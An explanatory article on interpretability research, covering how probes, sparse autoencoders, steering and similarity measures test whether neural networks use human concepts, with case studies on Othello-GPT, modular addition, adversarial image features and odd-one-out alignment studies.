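# Human-defined and model-native concepts: whether neural networks share our categories, and what follows when they do not

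## What are human-defined and model-native concepts?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Its designers choose the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but they do not choose what the network learns to respond to. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find this out. They have mostly looked for categories that people already had, such as dogs in an image classifier, king safety in a chess program, or harm and deception in a language model, and they have often found something that matches them. But a trained network may also use categories that no person has defined, or draw the boundaries of a familiar category differently. In those cases, a search for familiar categories gives a partial account of the network, and sometimes a wrong one.

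Researchers define *concept* in more than one way. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of a chess program, calls a concept a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it leaves out whatever is irrelevant. For example, a person or an algorithm that has learned what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal computations, emphasizes recognition instead. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, as the idea of a financial institution does in every sentence where "bank" means that and not the side of a river. Both treat a concept as a category or distinction that sorts cases and helps to solve a task, which is enough for most purposes,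 and neither requires that anyone has a word for it.

A *human-defined concept* is one that people chose and labelled before they looked inside the model. For example, a team might label a thousand photographs as showing a dog or not, then search a network for whatever tracks those labels. It matters who chooses the concepts. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out that a doctor may find "intraepithelial" essential in an explanation that the patient would not understand. They also note that labels from an existing dataset can have familiar names but meanings that the user would not accept under those names.

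A *model-native concept* is a distinction that a model uses in its computation, whether or not people have a word for it. Imagine camera software that sets the focus the same way for dogs, toddlers and dropped keys, because all of them are small things that people photograph from above against a floor. That grouping would be native to the software, though English has no noun for it. Without the requirement that the model uses the distinction, any property of its internal states would count. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network with N possible internal states has 2^N possible yes-or-no properties of those states, most of them arbitrary. A property becomes one of the model's representations only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in what the network computes. A concept can be both model-native and human-defined, as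 "dog" would be if a network really does sort by dog.

An *ontology* is the set of concepts, and the relations between them, that a person or a model uses to describe the world. In a supermarket's ontology, for example, cheddar is a cheese, cheese is dairy, and dairy is not produce. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the concepts in two ontologies do not correspond one to one, as when a botanist classifies the tomato as a fruit and a cook classifies it as a vegetable. The two can talk about tomatoes, but they would bring different things if asked for all the fruit.

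### How researchers look inside a network

A network processes its input in successive layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its *activations*. Anyone who has the network can read the activations exactly, but they come without labels, and a single entry seldom has a single meaning. Barez and colleagues describe how individual entries often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. One explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has entries.

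Researchers therefore look at combinations of entries. A *direction* is a list of weights, one for each entry, or equivalently a vector in the space of activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how far the input extends along the direction. With activations (2, 0, 1) and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that a high score means the concept is strongly present. Barez and colleagues collect evidence that this is a useful approximation for some concepts but fails for others, which occupy curves or more complicated shapes. Even when a direction works well, the network may also encode the concept elsewhere.

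A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a human label from a model's activations. They run the labelled dog photographs through the network, record one layer's activations for each, fit the probe on some of the photographs and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the information is present at that layer in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network that identifies breeds might carry some trace of whether the dog is standing on grass, and a probe for grass would then succeed even if the choice of breed never depended on the grass. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, quotes a warning from earlier work that a complex probe may itself infer a feature that the network does not use. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a simple probe cannot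 read.

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts without the labels that probes need. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any one input. It approximates the activations h by Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of weights that are mostly zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, scaled by λ. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and try to say what they have in common. This can turn up candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't give a complete list of the model's concepts. Barez and colleagues report that two runs on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of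 their directions. A direction can also miss cases that seem to fit it. For example, one that appears to stand for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific direction for "short" activates instead.

*Steering* means changing activations along a direction to see whether behaviour changes too. The researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv while the model is running, where v is the direction and α the strength. A common choice of v is the average of the activations over cases that show some behaviour, minus the average over cases that do not. Pierucci and colleagues cite the best-known result of this kind, which concerns a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it from a model's activations substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them. Steering thus gives evidence that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe cannot,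 but it is weaker evidence of what the direction means. Barez and colleagues caution that steering may change several concepts at once or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route, and that a direction that works on one kind of input may fail on another.

### Two overlapping sets

In 2022 Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew what is now the usual picture of how human and machine concepts relate. It shows two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what machines represent, which form three regions. In a keynote that year, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described a long-term aim of creating a language in which people could ask an AI system why it had made a decision.

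The shared region, M∩H, contains concepts that both machines and people have. King safety is a plausible member, since researchers had found correlates of it inside chess programs. H−M contains concepts that only people have. For a network that has seen nothing but chess positions, an opponent's nerves would belong there, because the positions do not record what a player across the board can notice. M−H contains concepts that only machines have. The standard example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move astonished expert commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that behind it lay a general concept that people had not thought of and do not yet understand.

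That reading of the move is a conjecture. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as a possible source of superhuman play, along with new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. A program can find a surprising move by calculating further ahead than any person could, without using a concept that humans lack. Because a surprising move isn't enough to show that a concept lies in M−H, their study of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, tries to extract such concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

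Pierucci and colleagues offer a more abstract reason to expect M−H to have members. There are only countably many finite descriptions in words, formulas or code. If one idealises a network's internal states as an infinite set, its possible properties are uncountable, so some of them have no finite description. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns all possible properties, and the arbitrary ones vastly outnumber those that any network uses. A real network also has finitely many states, so the question becomes how long a description would have to be, not whether one exists. The argument shows that concepts beyond human description are possible, but its proponents agree that whether trained networks have them is an empirical question. They also define H differently from Kim. Their H is the part of M that people can interpret, so it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. Kim's version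 includes these concepts, which is useful for questions of safety because a model may lack a concept that its overseers care about.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Human and model concepts can fail to match in at least three ways. A diagram with one circle for human concepts and another for model concepts represents only one of these well, because it shows each concept as either shared or not.

The simplest case is a *missing concept*, where one side has a distinction that the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues mention a mild example from human language, the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which describes the warmth and cosiness of social occasions. English has no single word for this, but an English speaker can quickly learn to use the term. A failed probe may reveal that a model lacks a human concept, but probing won't reveal a concept that people lack, because nobody knows to train a probe for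 it.

In other cases, humans and a model both have a concept but draw its boundary in different places. Human languages can differ in this way too. Russian requires a speaker to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, while English uses "blue" for both. With a model, a familiar label can hide the difference. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation followed the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well on a standard test set. Hewitt and colleagues propose writing its concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M, because it probably differs from the human notion in systematic ways. They expect the same of most concepts that humans and models seem to share. Researchers can easily miss such differences. If the model's category and the human one agree on 95 cases in 100, a probe that reads off the model's category scores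 95 percent, and researchers may dismiss the other five cases as noise even though those may be the ones that matter.

The remaining kind concerns *variables*. Both sides hold the same information but describe it with different quantities. One person may describe a rectangle by its width and height, another by its area and the ratio of its sides. Each description can be worked out from the other, but the quantities do not match up one to one. A rectangle 6 wide and 2 high has area 12 and ratio 3. If the area quadruples and the ratio stays the same, both width and height double. A researcher who steered a model along its "area" direction would see width and height change together and might conclude that the model confuses them. A linear probe for width would also be imperfect, because width is the square root of area times ratio, not a weighted sum of the two.

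Language models provide a real but benign example. Work by Engels and others, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use the circle for arithmetic on days. A search for seven separate "day" directions would miss that structure. Once someone had thought of a circle, the structure was easy to translate into human terms, but translation may not always be easy.

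The three kinds overlap. The Russian case could count as a missing concept, because English has no basic word for *siniy*, or as a boundary drawn in a different place. As Pierucci and colleagues note, having a word for something is different from having a representation of it, and English speakers can see the difference between light and dark blue.

### Why human labels lead back to shared concepts

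*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two broad ways to study a network's insides. One is to take the network apart and then work out what each part does. The other is to propose concepts that the network might use and look for parts that correspond to them. Most familiar tools take the second approach. Probes need labelled cases, and averaging-based steering needs cases that someone has already sorted by the chosen property. Concept bottleneck models build this dependence on human-defined concepts into the network, which must first predict those concepts and then compute its answers only from them.

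This procedure cannot identify a member of M−H, a concept the model has and humans lack, as such, because it tests only distinctions that people have already labelled. A researcher picks a concept from H, gathers examples with and without it, and searches M for something that separates them. If the search succeeds, the result is a member of the overlap, or close enough to pass for one. If it fails, the concept may lie in H−M, or the method may have been too weak. The search can also turn up a member of M−H that happens to correlate with the human labels, but researchers then report it under the human name.

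Sparse autoencoders find features without predefined labels, but the reliance on human concepts partly returns afterwards, because researchers commonly judge the features by whether they can describe them coherently. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the insides of models have looked so familiar largely because interpretability methods mostly detect what people can already name. Part of the familiarity is surely genuine, since language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and human categories are among the strongest regularities in it. Methods that start from human labels cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because they would find familiar concepts in either case.

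The concepts that such methods miss are the most valuable ones for science, because a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors do can improve medicine further if doctors can learn what it bases its judgements on. These concepts also matter for safety, because people can only test and monitor for categories they can specify, such as deception or power-seeking, and a model's behaviour may depend on a distinction that none of those categories captures.

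## What does it look like when a network represents the world in its own terms?

The best-understood examples come from small networks trained on tasks with exact rules, such as a board game or a form of arithmetic, because researchers can check any description of them against a known right answer. Image classifiers offer a stranger example, whose meaning researchers still dispute.

### A board seen from the mover's side

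Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares on the far side of the board, so reconstructing a position from a list of moves takes effort.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a sequence of squares, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 percent of positions, compared with 93.29 percent before. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate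 on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, labelling each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes can only add up weighted activations, and the best had an error rate of 20.4 percent, not far below the 26.7 percent for linear probes on a network with random weights. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

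Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that there was a simpler description. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes a unit in the network that responded to opposite colours on alternate moves. On odd-numbered moves it responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black usually plays the odd moves and White the even ones, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one belonging to the player about to move.

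Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network that Li and colleagues had trained correctly classified 99.6 percent of squares.

Simple algebra shows why the choice of label matters so much. Suppose that for some occupied square the network's activations contain a score s, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when s and t have the same sign, so s × t is +1 for black discs and −1 for white ones. A linear probe would need weights a, b and c that make as + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require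 a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, so no weights work. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original probe did so. He also trained a linear colour probe on odd-numbered moves alone, where the colours never swap roles. It was nearly perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once he reversed its answers.

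*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), an independent re-test, found the same pattern, with somewhat higher error rates because it used fewer training positions. The table gives the error rate of the best probe of each kind.

| Study | Linear probe, colour | Nonlinear probe, colour | Linear probe, mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20.4% | 1.7% | not tried |
| Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
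| Garg | 25.5% | 10.8% | 1.4% |

As a baseline, Garg also tested a simple predictor that received the history of each square, including who had played there and how long ago, but never flipped a disc. It was right about 80 percent of the time. The linear colour probe was right only 74.5 percent of the time, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine or theirs" scores well above this baseline.

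The lesson also applies to language models. Garg compared published probes of these models with predictors that saw only the text. One earlier study had read the locations of New York City places from the activations of Llama-2-70B with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.36. A predictor that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.33. For places around the world, the probe had a clearer lead, scoring 0.91 against 0.61 for the text-only predictor. A high probe score can reflect information that was easy to get from the input, and researchers can't tell whether it does without such a baseline.

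### Does the network use the board?

Both Othello studies also changed the network's activations to see whether its moves changed. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for a single square, as if its disc had been flipped. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The intervention reduced the average from 2.72 errors per position to 0.10. Li and colleagues had got similar results with a more complicated method, even for positions that no legal game can reach. This is good evidence that the network uses something close to the board when it chooses moves.

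It doesn't follow that the network represents the board the way a person does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Near the end, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. The board representation still had some influence, because changing it late in the game changed the predictions. The researchers guess that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses more than one.

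In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on Othello games, then gave each one small, artificial tasks in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that represents the game as board positions should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should be able to give different answers for different positions. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on treating the same board alike and 0.62 on telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board when it learned new tasks.

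The networks instead seemed to group together different boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the board, the result was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. This grouping is a plausible model-native concept. It's useless to someone trying to win, since two positions with the same legal moves can differ greatly in strength, but it's all a network needs if its only task is to name a legal move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this grouping to training. The part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next move favours squares that affect which moves are legal.

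These findings do not directly contradict the 99.6 percent probe result, because the tests measure different things and Vafa and colleagues did not use the original Othello-GPT. The probe tests whether the state of each square can be read from the activations. Even at 99.6 percent per square, about a quarter of boards would contain a mistake if the errors were independent. Vafa and colleagues test what a network relies on when it has to learn something new. A network can hold nearly the whole board in a readable form, use much of it to choose moves, and still generalise by legal moves when the task changes.

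### Adding numbers by turning a circle

The Othello network used a different variable from the one researchers expected. In networks that do arithmetic, researchers have found a familiar quantity encoded in an unfamiliar way.

Modular addition is addition on a loop. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), another study led by Nanda, examined small transformers that had learned such sums. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a loop of 113 numbers, on which 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network was trained only on examples of correct sums. It first memorised them and failed on new ones, and much later began to get new ones right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Barez and colleagues recount that measurements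 of the network's internal parts show the general method forming gradually during the long period before performance on new sums improved.

That method uses rotation. The network represents each number a by an angle wa, in the form of the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole number of turns divided by 113. To add a and b it combines the values through the identity

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b)).

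The network adds two numbers by multiplying and subtracting, using the identity cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b) = cos(a + b). Take 55 + 71 modulo 113, with one full turn spread over the 113 numbers, about 3.19 degrees each. Then 55 is an angle of 175.2 degrees and 71 is 226.2 degrees. Their cosines are −0.997 and −0.692, and their sines are 0.083 and −0.722, so the identity gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750. The angle for the answer, 13, is 41.4 degrees, and its cosine is also 0.750. The network never has to subtract 113, because a turn of 360 degrees brings an angle back to where it started.

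A cosine of 0.750 fits 100 as well as 13, because their angles are equally far from zero in opposite directions. The calculation therefore also needs the sine of the sum, which comes from a similar identity. One circle also separates neighbouring answers poorly, because 13 and 14 are only about three degrees apart. The network therefore uses several circles that turn at different speeds, and combines them so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them. To check that the network relied on these circles, the study removed all frequencies except the key ones in one test, and only the key ones in another.

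A linear probe for size would do badly on one of these circles. A researcher might train one expecting a score that rises steadily from 0 to 112, but the score along any direction across a circle rises and then falls again. The researcher might then report that the network does not represent quantity, when in fact it represents quantity in a way that suits its task, in which 112 and 0 are neighbours. People can understand this method, since the trigonometric identity behind it is in school textbooks, but someone adding two numbers would be unlikely to think of using it.

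A researcher could correctly identify how a network represents its inputs and still be wrong about what it computes with them. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and others, who found that transformers arrange the numbers in circles and then apply one of two methods. One, called the Clock, resembles the addition of angles above. The other, called the Pizza, is unfamiliar but still interpretable.

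Large language models, though not trained specifically for arithmetic, appear to do something related. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several of them represent numbers as points on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. If each turn covered ten numbers, for example, 7, 17 and 27 would share an angle, which records the last digit, but differ in height, which records the size. To test this, they replaced a model's activations for one number in a sum with the point the fitted helix predicted for a different number, and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked even for numbers they had left out when fitting the helix. It failed when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, so the result depended on the helix's shape and not just on a fit flexible enough to match anything.

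Removing the helix from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer, so the helix is a good account of what these models use for addition. It is an incomplete account of their concept of number, though, because it was not enough for some other number tasks. The models seem to hold further information about numbers in some other form.

### Image features that people cannot see

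Both arithmetic and Othello have rules that people can write down, so once someone finds the right description, others can check it. Image classification has no such rules, and here a network may depend on cues that people can't perceive. If someone makes tiny changes to a photograph of a dog, a classifier may call it a cat, though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, and a common explanation is that they result from faults in the network.

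Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data. Such a pattern, or feature, is useful if it helps predict the label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes small changes to the image. The ears and muzzle of a dog are robust features. A non-robust feature predicts the label well in ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can erase or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard image datasets are full of non-robust features and that classifiers learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

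Their main experiment trained a network on images that look mislabeled to people. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until a trained classifier called it a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did the same for the entire training set, choosing each new label at random so that nothing a person could see in a picture predicted its label. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images, and it classified ordinary, correctly labeled photographs well. Only the invisible alterations connected the training pictures to their labels, so the alterations must have carried patterns that go with those labels in ordinary photographs.

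*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also describes a second version, in which the new label followed a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labeled "cat". This is a harder test because the visible features now predict the training label, so a network that learned from muzzles and ears would call ordinary dogs cats.

The main objection is that the experiment doesn't explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some of them use no predictive pattern and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights. If so, fooling a classifier is not enough to show that it has a concept people lack. The relabelling experiment still supports the claim that some adversarial changes use predictive patterns, because a pattern that existed only in the first network's weights would not help the second network classify ordinary photographs.

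*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the features behind adversarial examples were as useful as the natural contents of an image, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, without training on labels. It concludes that they are not real features. On this view, they help classifiers match images to labels but don't amount to knowledge of what is in the picture. They could still be model-native concepts, because the classifier does use them.

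Non-robust features may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are entangled with robust features that people do recognise. A classifier may respond to a small but highly predictive part of a visible feature, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily alter. If that's right, much of what looks like a concept we lack is a familiar concept with unfamiliar boundaries.

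A successful probe for whiskers cannot show whether a cat classifier relies on whiskers as people see them, on a fine texture within them, or on a pattern elsewhere in the image that tends to occur with them. To find out, researchers would have to change the whiskers and the texture separately and see which change alters the classifier's answer.

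## How is agreement between human and model concepts measured?

A probe tests one labelled concept at a time, so it can't show whether a network organises a whole set of things as people do. Researchers can instead compare which things people treat as alike with which things a network treats as alike. They call the degree of agreement *representational alignment*. They don't need to list the concepts in advance, because judgements of similarity depend on whatever categories people and the network use.

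### The odd-one-out task

Similarity ratings are hard to compare across people, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. In the odd-one-out task, a participant instead sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. Someone who picks the car from a dog, a cat and a car has judged the dog and the cat to be the most similar pair. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks process photographs and drawings, defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials showing both in which people picked the third object. If people pick the third object in 90 of 100 trials that show the dog and the cat, the similarity of dog and cat is 0.9.

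The THINGS database contains photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from animals to tools. For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), Hebart, Contier and colleagues asked 12,340 people online to pick the odd one out of three objects, and collected 4.70 million choices. Covering every possible trio once would take 1.06 billion choices, so they fitted a statistical model that scores each object on a set of dimensions and predicts choices from the scores. The fitted model has 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, such as "plant-related" or "dessert". It correctly predicted about 64 percent of choices held out from fitting, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

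That score is close to the best possible, because people often disagree. To estimate the ceiling, researchers had 30 people judge the same 1,000 trios, then predicted each person's answers from the most common answer among the other 29. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports that these predictions were correct 67.8 percent of the time. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't be expected to do better.

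Some of this disagreement reflects stable differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same trio twice, the answers matched about 86 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trios later and people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, the gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that the pooled data describe an average person whom many real people resemble only loosely.

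People's answers also depend on what they are asked to judge. The original task let people decide what "different" meant. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had people judge trios of objects separately by appearance, by function and by the settings where they occur. A tennis ball goes with an orange by appearance and with a racket by setting. A network that disagrees with people may therefore be using a criterion that people would also use if asked.

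A network can do the same task without seeing any instructions. Researchers run each picture through it, record the activations at one layer, and compute a similarity S for each pair by multiplying the two lists of activations entry by entry and adding the products. The odd one out is the object outside the most similar pair. To get probabilities instead of a single answer, Avitan and Golan use

p(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

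where a, b and c are the three objects and a larger T makes the choices more random. They set T so that the network's answers varied as much as people's did.

### Comparing two tables of similarities

Once both sides have a similarity for every pair of objects, researchers can compare the two tables directly. This is *representational similarity analysis*, which neuroscientists use to compare brain regions, behaviour and computer models. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe how researchers record each system's responses to the same objects, calculate how similar or dissimilar the responses are for each pair, and then correlate the two systems' tables. The comparison uses only relations between objects, so researchers do not need to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit in the network.

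When the two sets of similarities may not be on the same scale, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only their order. Suppose people and a model produce these similarities for four objects:

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.90 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| car, bus | 0.80 | 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 9 |
| dog, car | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 4 |
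| dog, bus | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| cat, bus | 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 | 2 | 9 |
| cat, car | 0.15 | 6 | 0.15 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 26. With n pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)]. Here n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210, or about 0.26. A value of 1 would mean the two orders are the same, and 0 would mean they have no relation.

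The model distinguishes all four objects, since no two are interchangeable in its table, and a probe for "dog" might work perfectly. But it has grouped them by scene, as it might after training on photographs of dogs and cars on driveways and of cats and buses on city streets. Its table is the human one with the cat and the car swapped. It would also disagree with people on all four odd-one-out trios. Given the dog, the cat and the car, for example, people pick the car as the odd one out, while the model picks the cat. The correlation is still above zero, mainly because the dog-bus pair ranks fourth and the cat-car pair last in both tables.

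A score of 0.26 from four objects is weak evidence of any agreement. The usual check is to shuffle the names of the objects on one side and recalculate. Four names can be arranged in 24 ways, and 9 of these give a correlation of 0.26 or more. With hundreds of objects, a correlation of that size would be much less likely to arise by chance, but it could still come from a model that sorts mostly by scene.

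*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is another way to compare tables, used mostly to compare networks with each other. It keeps the size of each similarity instead of reducing it to a rank. Let K and L be the two tables, including each object's similarity to itself. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. Then

CKA = ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²),

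where each sum runs over every cell of the adjusted tables. The score is 1 if one adjusted table is a positive multiple of the other. If each object in the example has a similarity of 1 to itself, CKA is 0.29. That is misleading, because the cells that compare different objects contribute a negative amount, and the score is positive only because each object resembles itself. Such cells make up a quarter of a table for four objects but only about 0.05 percent of one for 1,854.

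### What fitting can hide

Neither of these scores changes the model's activations before comparing them. Regression does. If x is the list of activations for an object and y a list of measurements from the other system, such as the responses of neurons, regression looks for a matrix B that makes xB close to y. It minimises

Σ‖y − xB‖² + λ‖B‖²

over one set of objects, where the second term discourages large weights, and then tests the predictions on other objects. Odd-one-out choices provide no list y, so researchers fit a matrix W instead, and calculate similarities from xW for each object.

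Allowing this makes sense because a network might have the same features as people but weight them differently, which isn't a complete mismatch. But fitting can also remove the difference that researchers want to measure. In the example above, a matrix W that swaps the cat and the car turns the model's table into exactly the human one. Testing on new objects guards against this, but the best-scoring model still may not be the one most like people.

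Avitan and Golan used simulated participants, whose true representation they knew, to test whether comparing fitted networks reliably identifies the right one. They fitted each of 20 image networks to the human choices in THINGS. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices, with a realistic amount of disagreement, and fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. The network that generated the choices predicted them best less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 percent of the time even with 4.2 million.

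Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time, so fitted scores do carry information. But the errors were systematic. In particular, a version of OpenAI's CLIP often scored highest on data that another network had generated. Giving every network the same number of features to fit didn't help. Networks whose similarities had to change most during fitting were among the hardest to identify, which suggests that fitting had erased much of what distinguished them. Less flexible fitting made the true network easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. Real studies have a further problem because, unlike in the simulation, the true representation is never among the candidates.

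CKA did better in earlier tests that Avitan and Golan review. In one, it ranked the true network first whenever that network was among the candidates, while regression identified the true network in most cases but not all. Those tests compared noise-free activations, which is much easier than working with human answers.

Regression also gives different results in each direction. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, build on an earlier finding that image networks predict neurons' responses much better than the neurons predict the networks. A network that contained everything in a brain region and much more would produce this pattern. Measuring only the usual direction, from network to brain, would miss the extra material, including any concepts that only the model has.

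Kostousov and colleagues combine the two directions in one score, 2FR/(F + R), where F is the share of variation in the brain data that the network explains and R is the share of variation in the network that the brain data explain. If F is 50 percent and R is 10 percent, the score is about 17 percent, well below their average of 30 percent. They also trained an image network so that fewer dimensions carried most of the variation in its activations. This raised R from 12 to 29 percent and the combined score from about 20 to 31 percent, while F fell modestly. The gap between F and R therefore depends partly on how a network is trained. Part of the gap may also come from the brain data, which covered only 168 recording sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, so some of what looks unique to the network could be present in unrecorded neurons.

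### Comparing concepts one by one

A single score cannot identify which concepts differ. Researchers can instead break each system's representation into candidate concepts, for example with sparse autoencoders, and match them up. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers call "concept alignment". *Translation* means that a description of an input in one model's concepts can be used to reconstruct the other model's activations. *Concept consistency* means that the two models' descriptions match, so that each numbered concept is active to the same degree in both.

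In theory, translation and consistency guarantee each other if the concepts reconstruct the activations perfectly and no two descriptions give the same result. In practice, neither guaranteed the other when Dhimoila and colleagues compared pairs of image networks. Autoencoders trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation but only 0.22 on consistency. Those trained for consistency scored 0.60 on consistency and 0.14 on translation, no better than those trained for neither. Good translation is therefore poor evidence that two systems use the same concepts, as with the two descriptions of a rectangle in the first section.

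They also checked their overall score against human judgement. Participants saw images that strongly activated a concept in one network and chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching concept in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for pairs with good alignment scores as for pairs with poor ones. People can therefore see some of what the score measures, though it still compares networks with each other.

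In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier, by extracting dimensions from the odd-one-out choices of each, using the same procedure. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human and network tables of similarities had an overall correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions reached 0.80, while others matched much less well.

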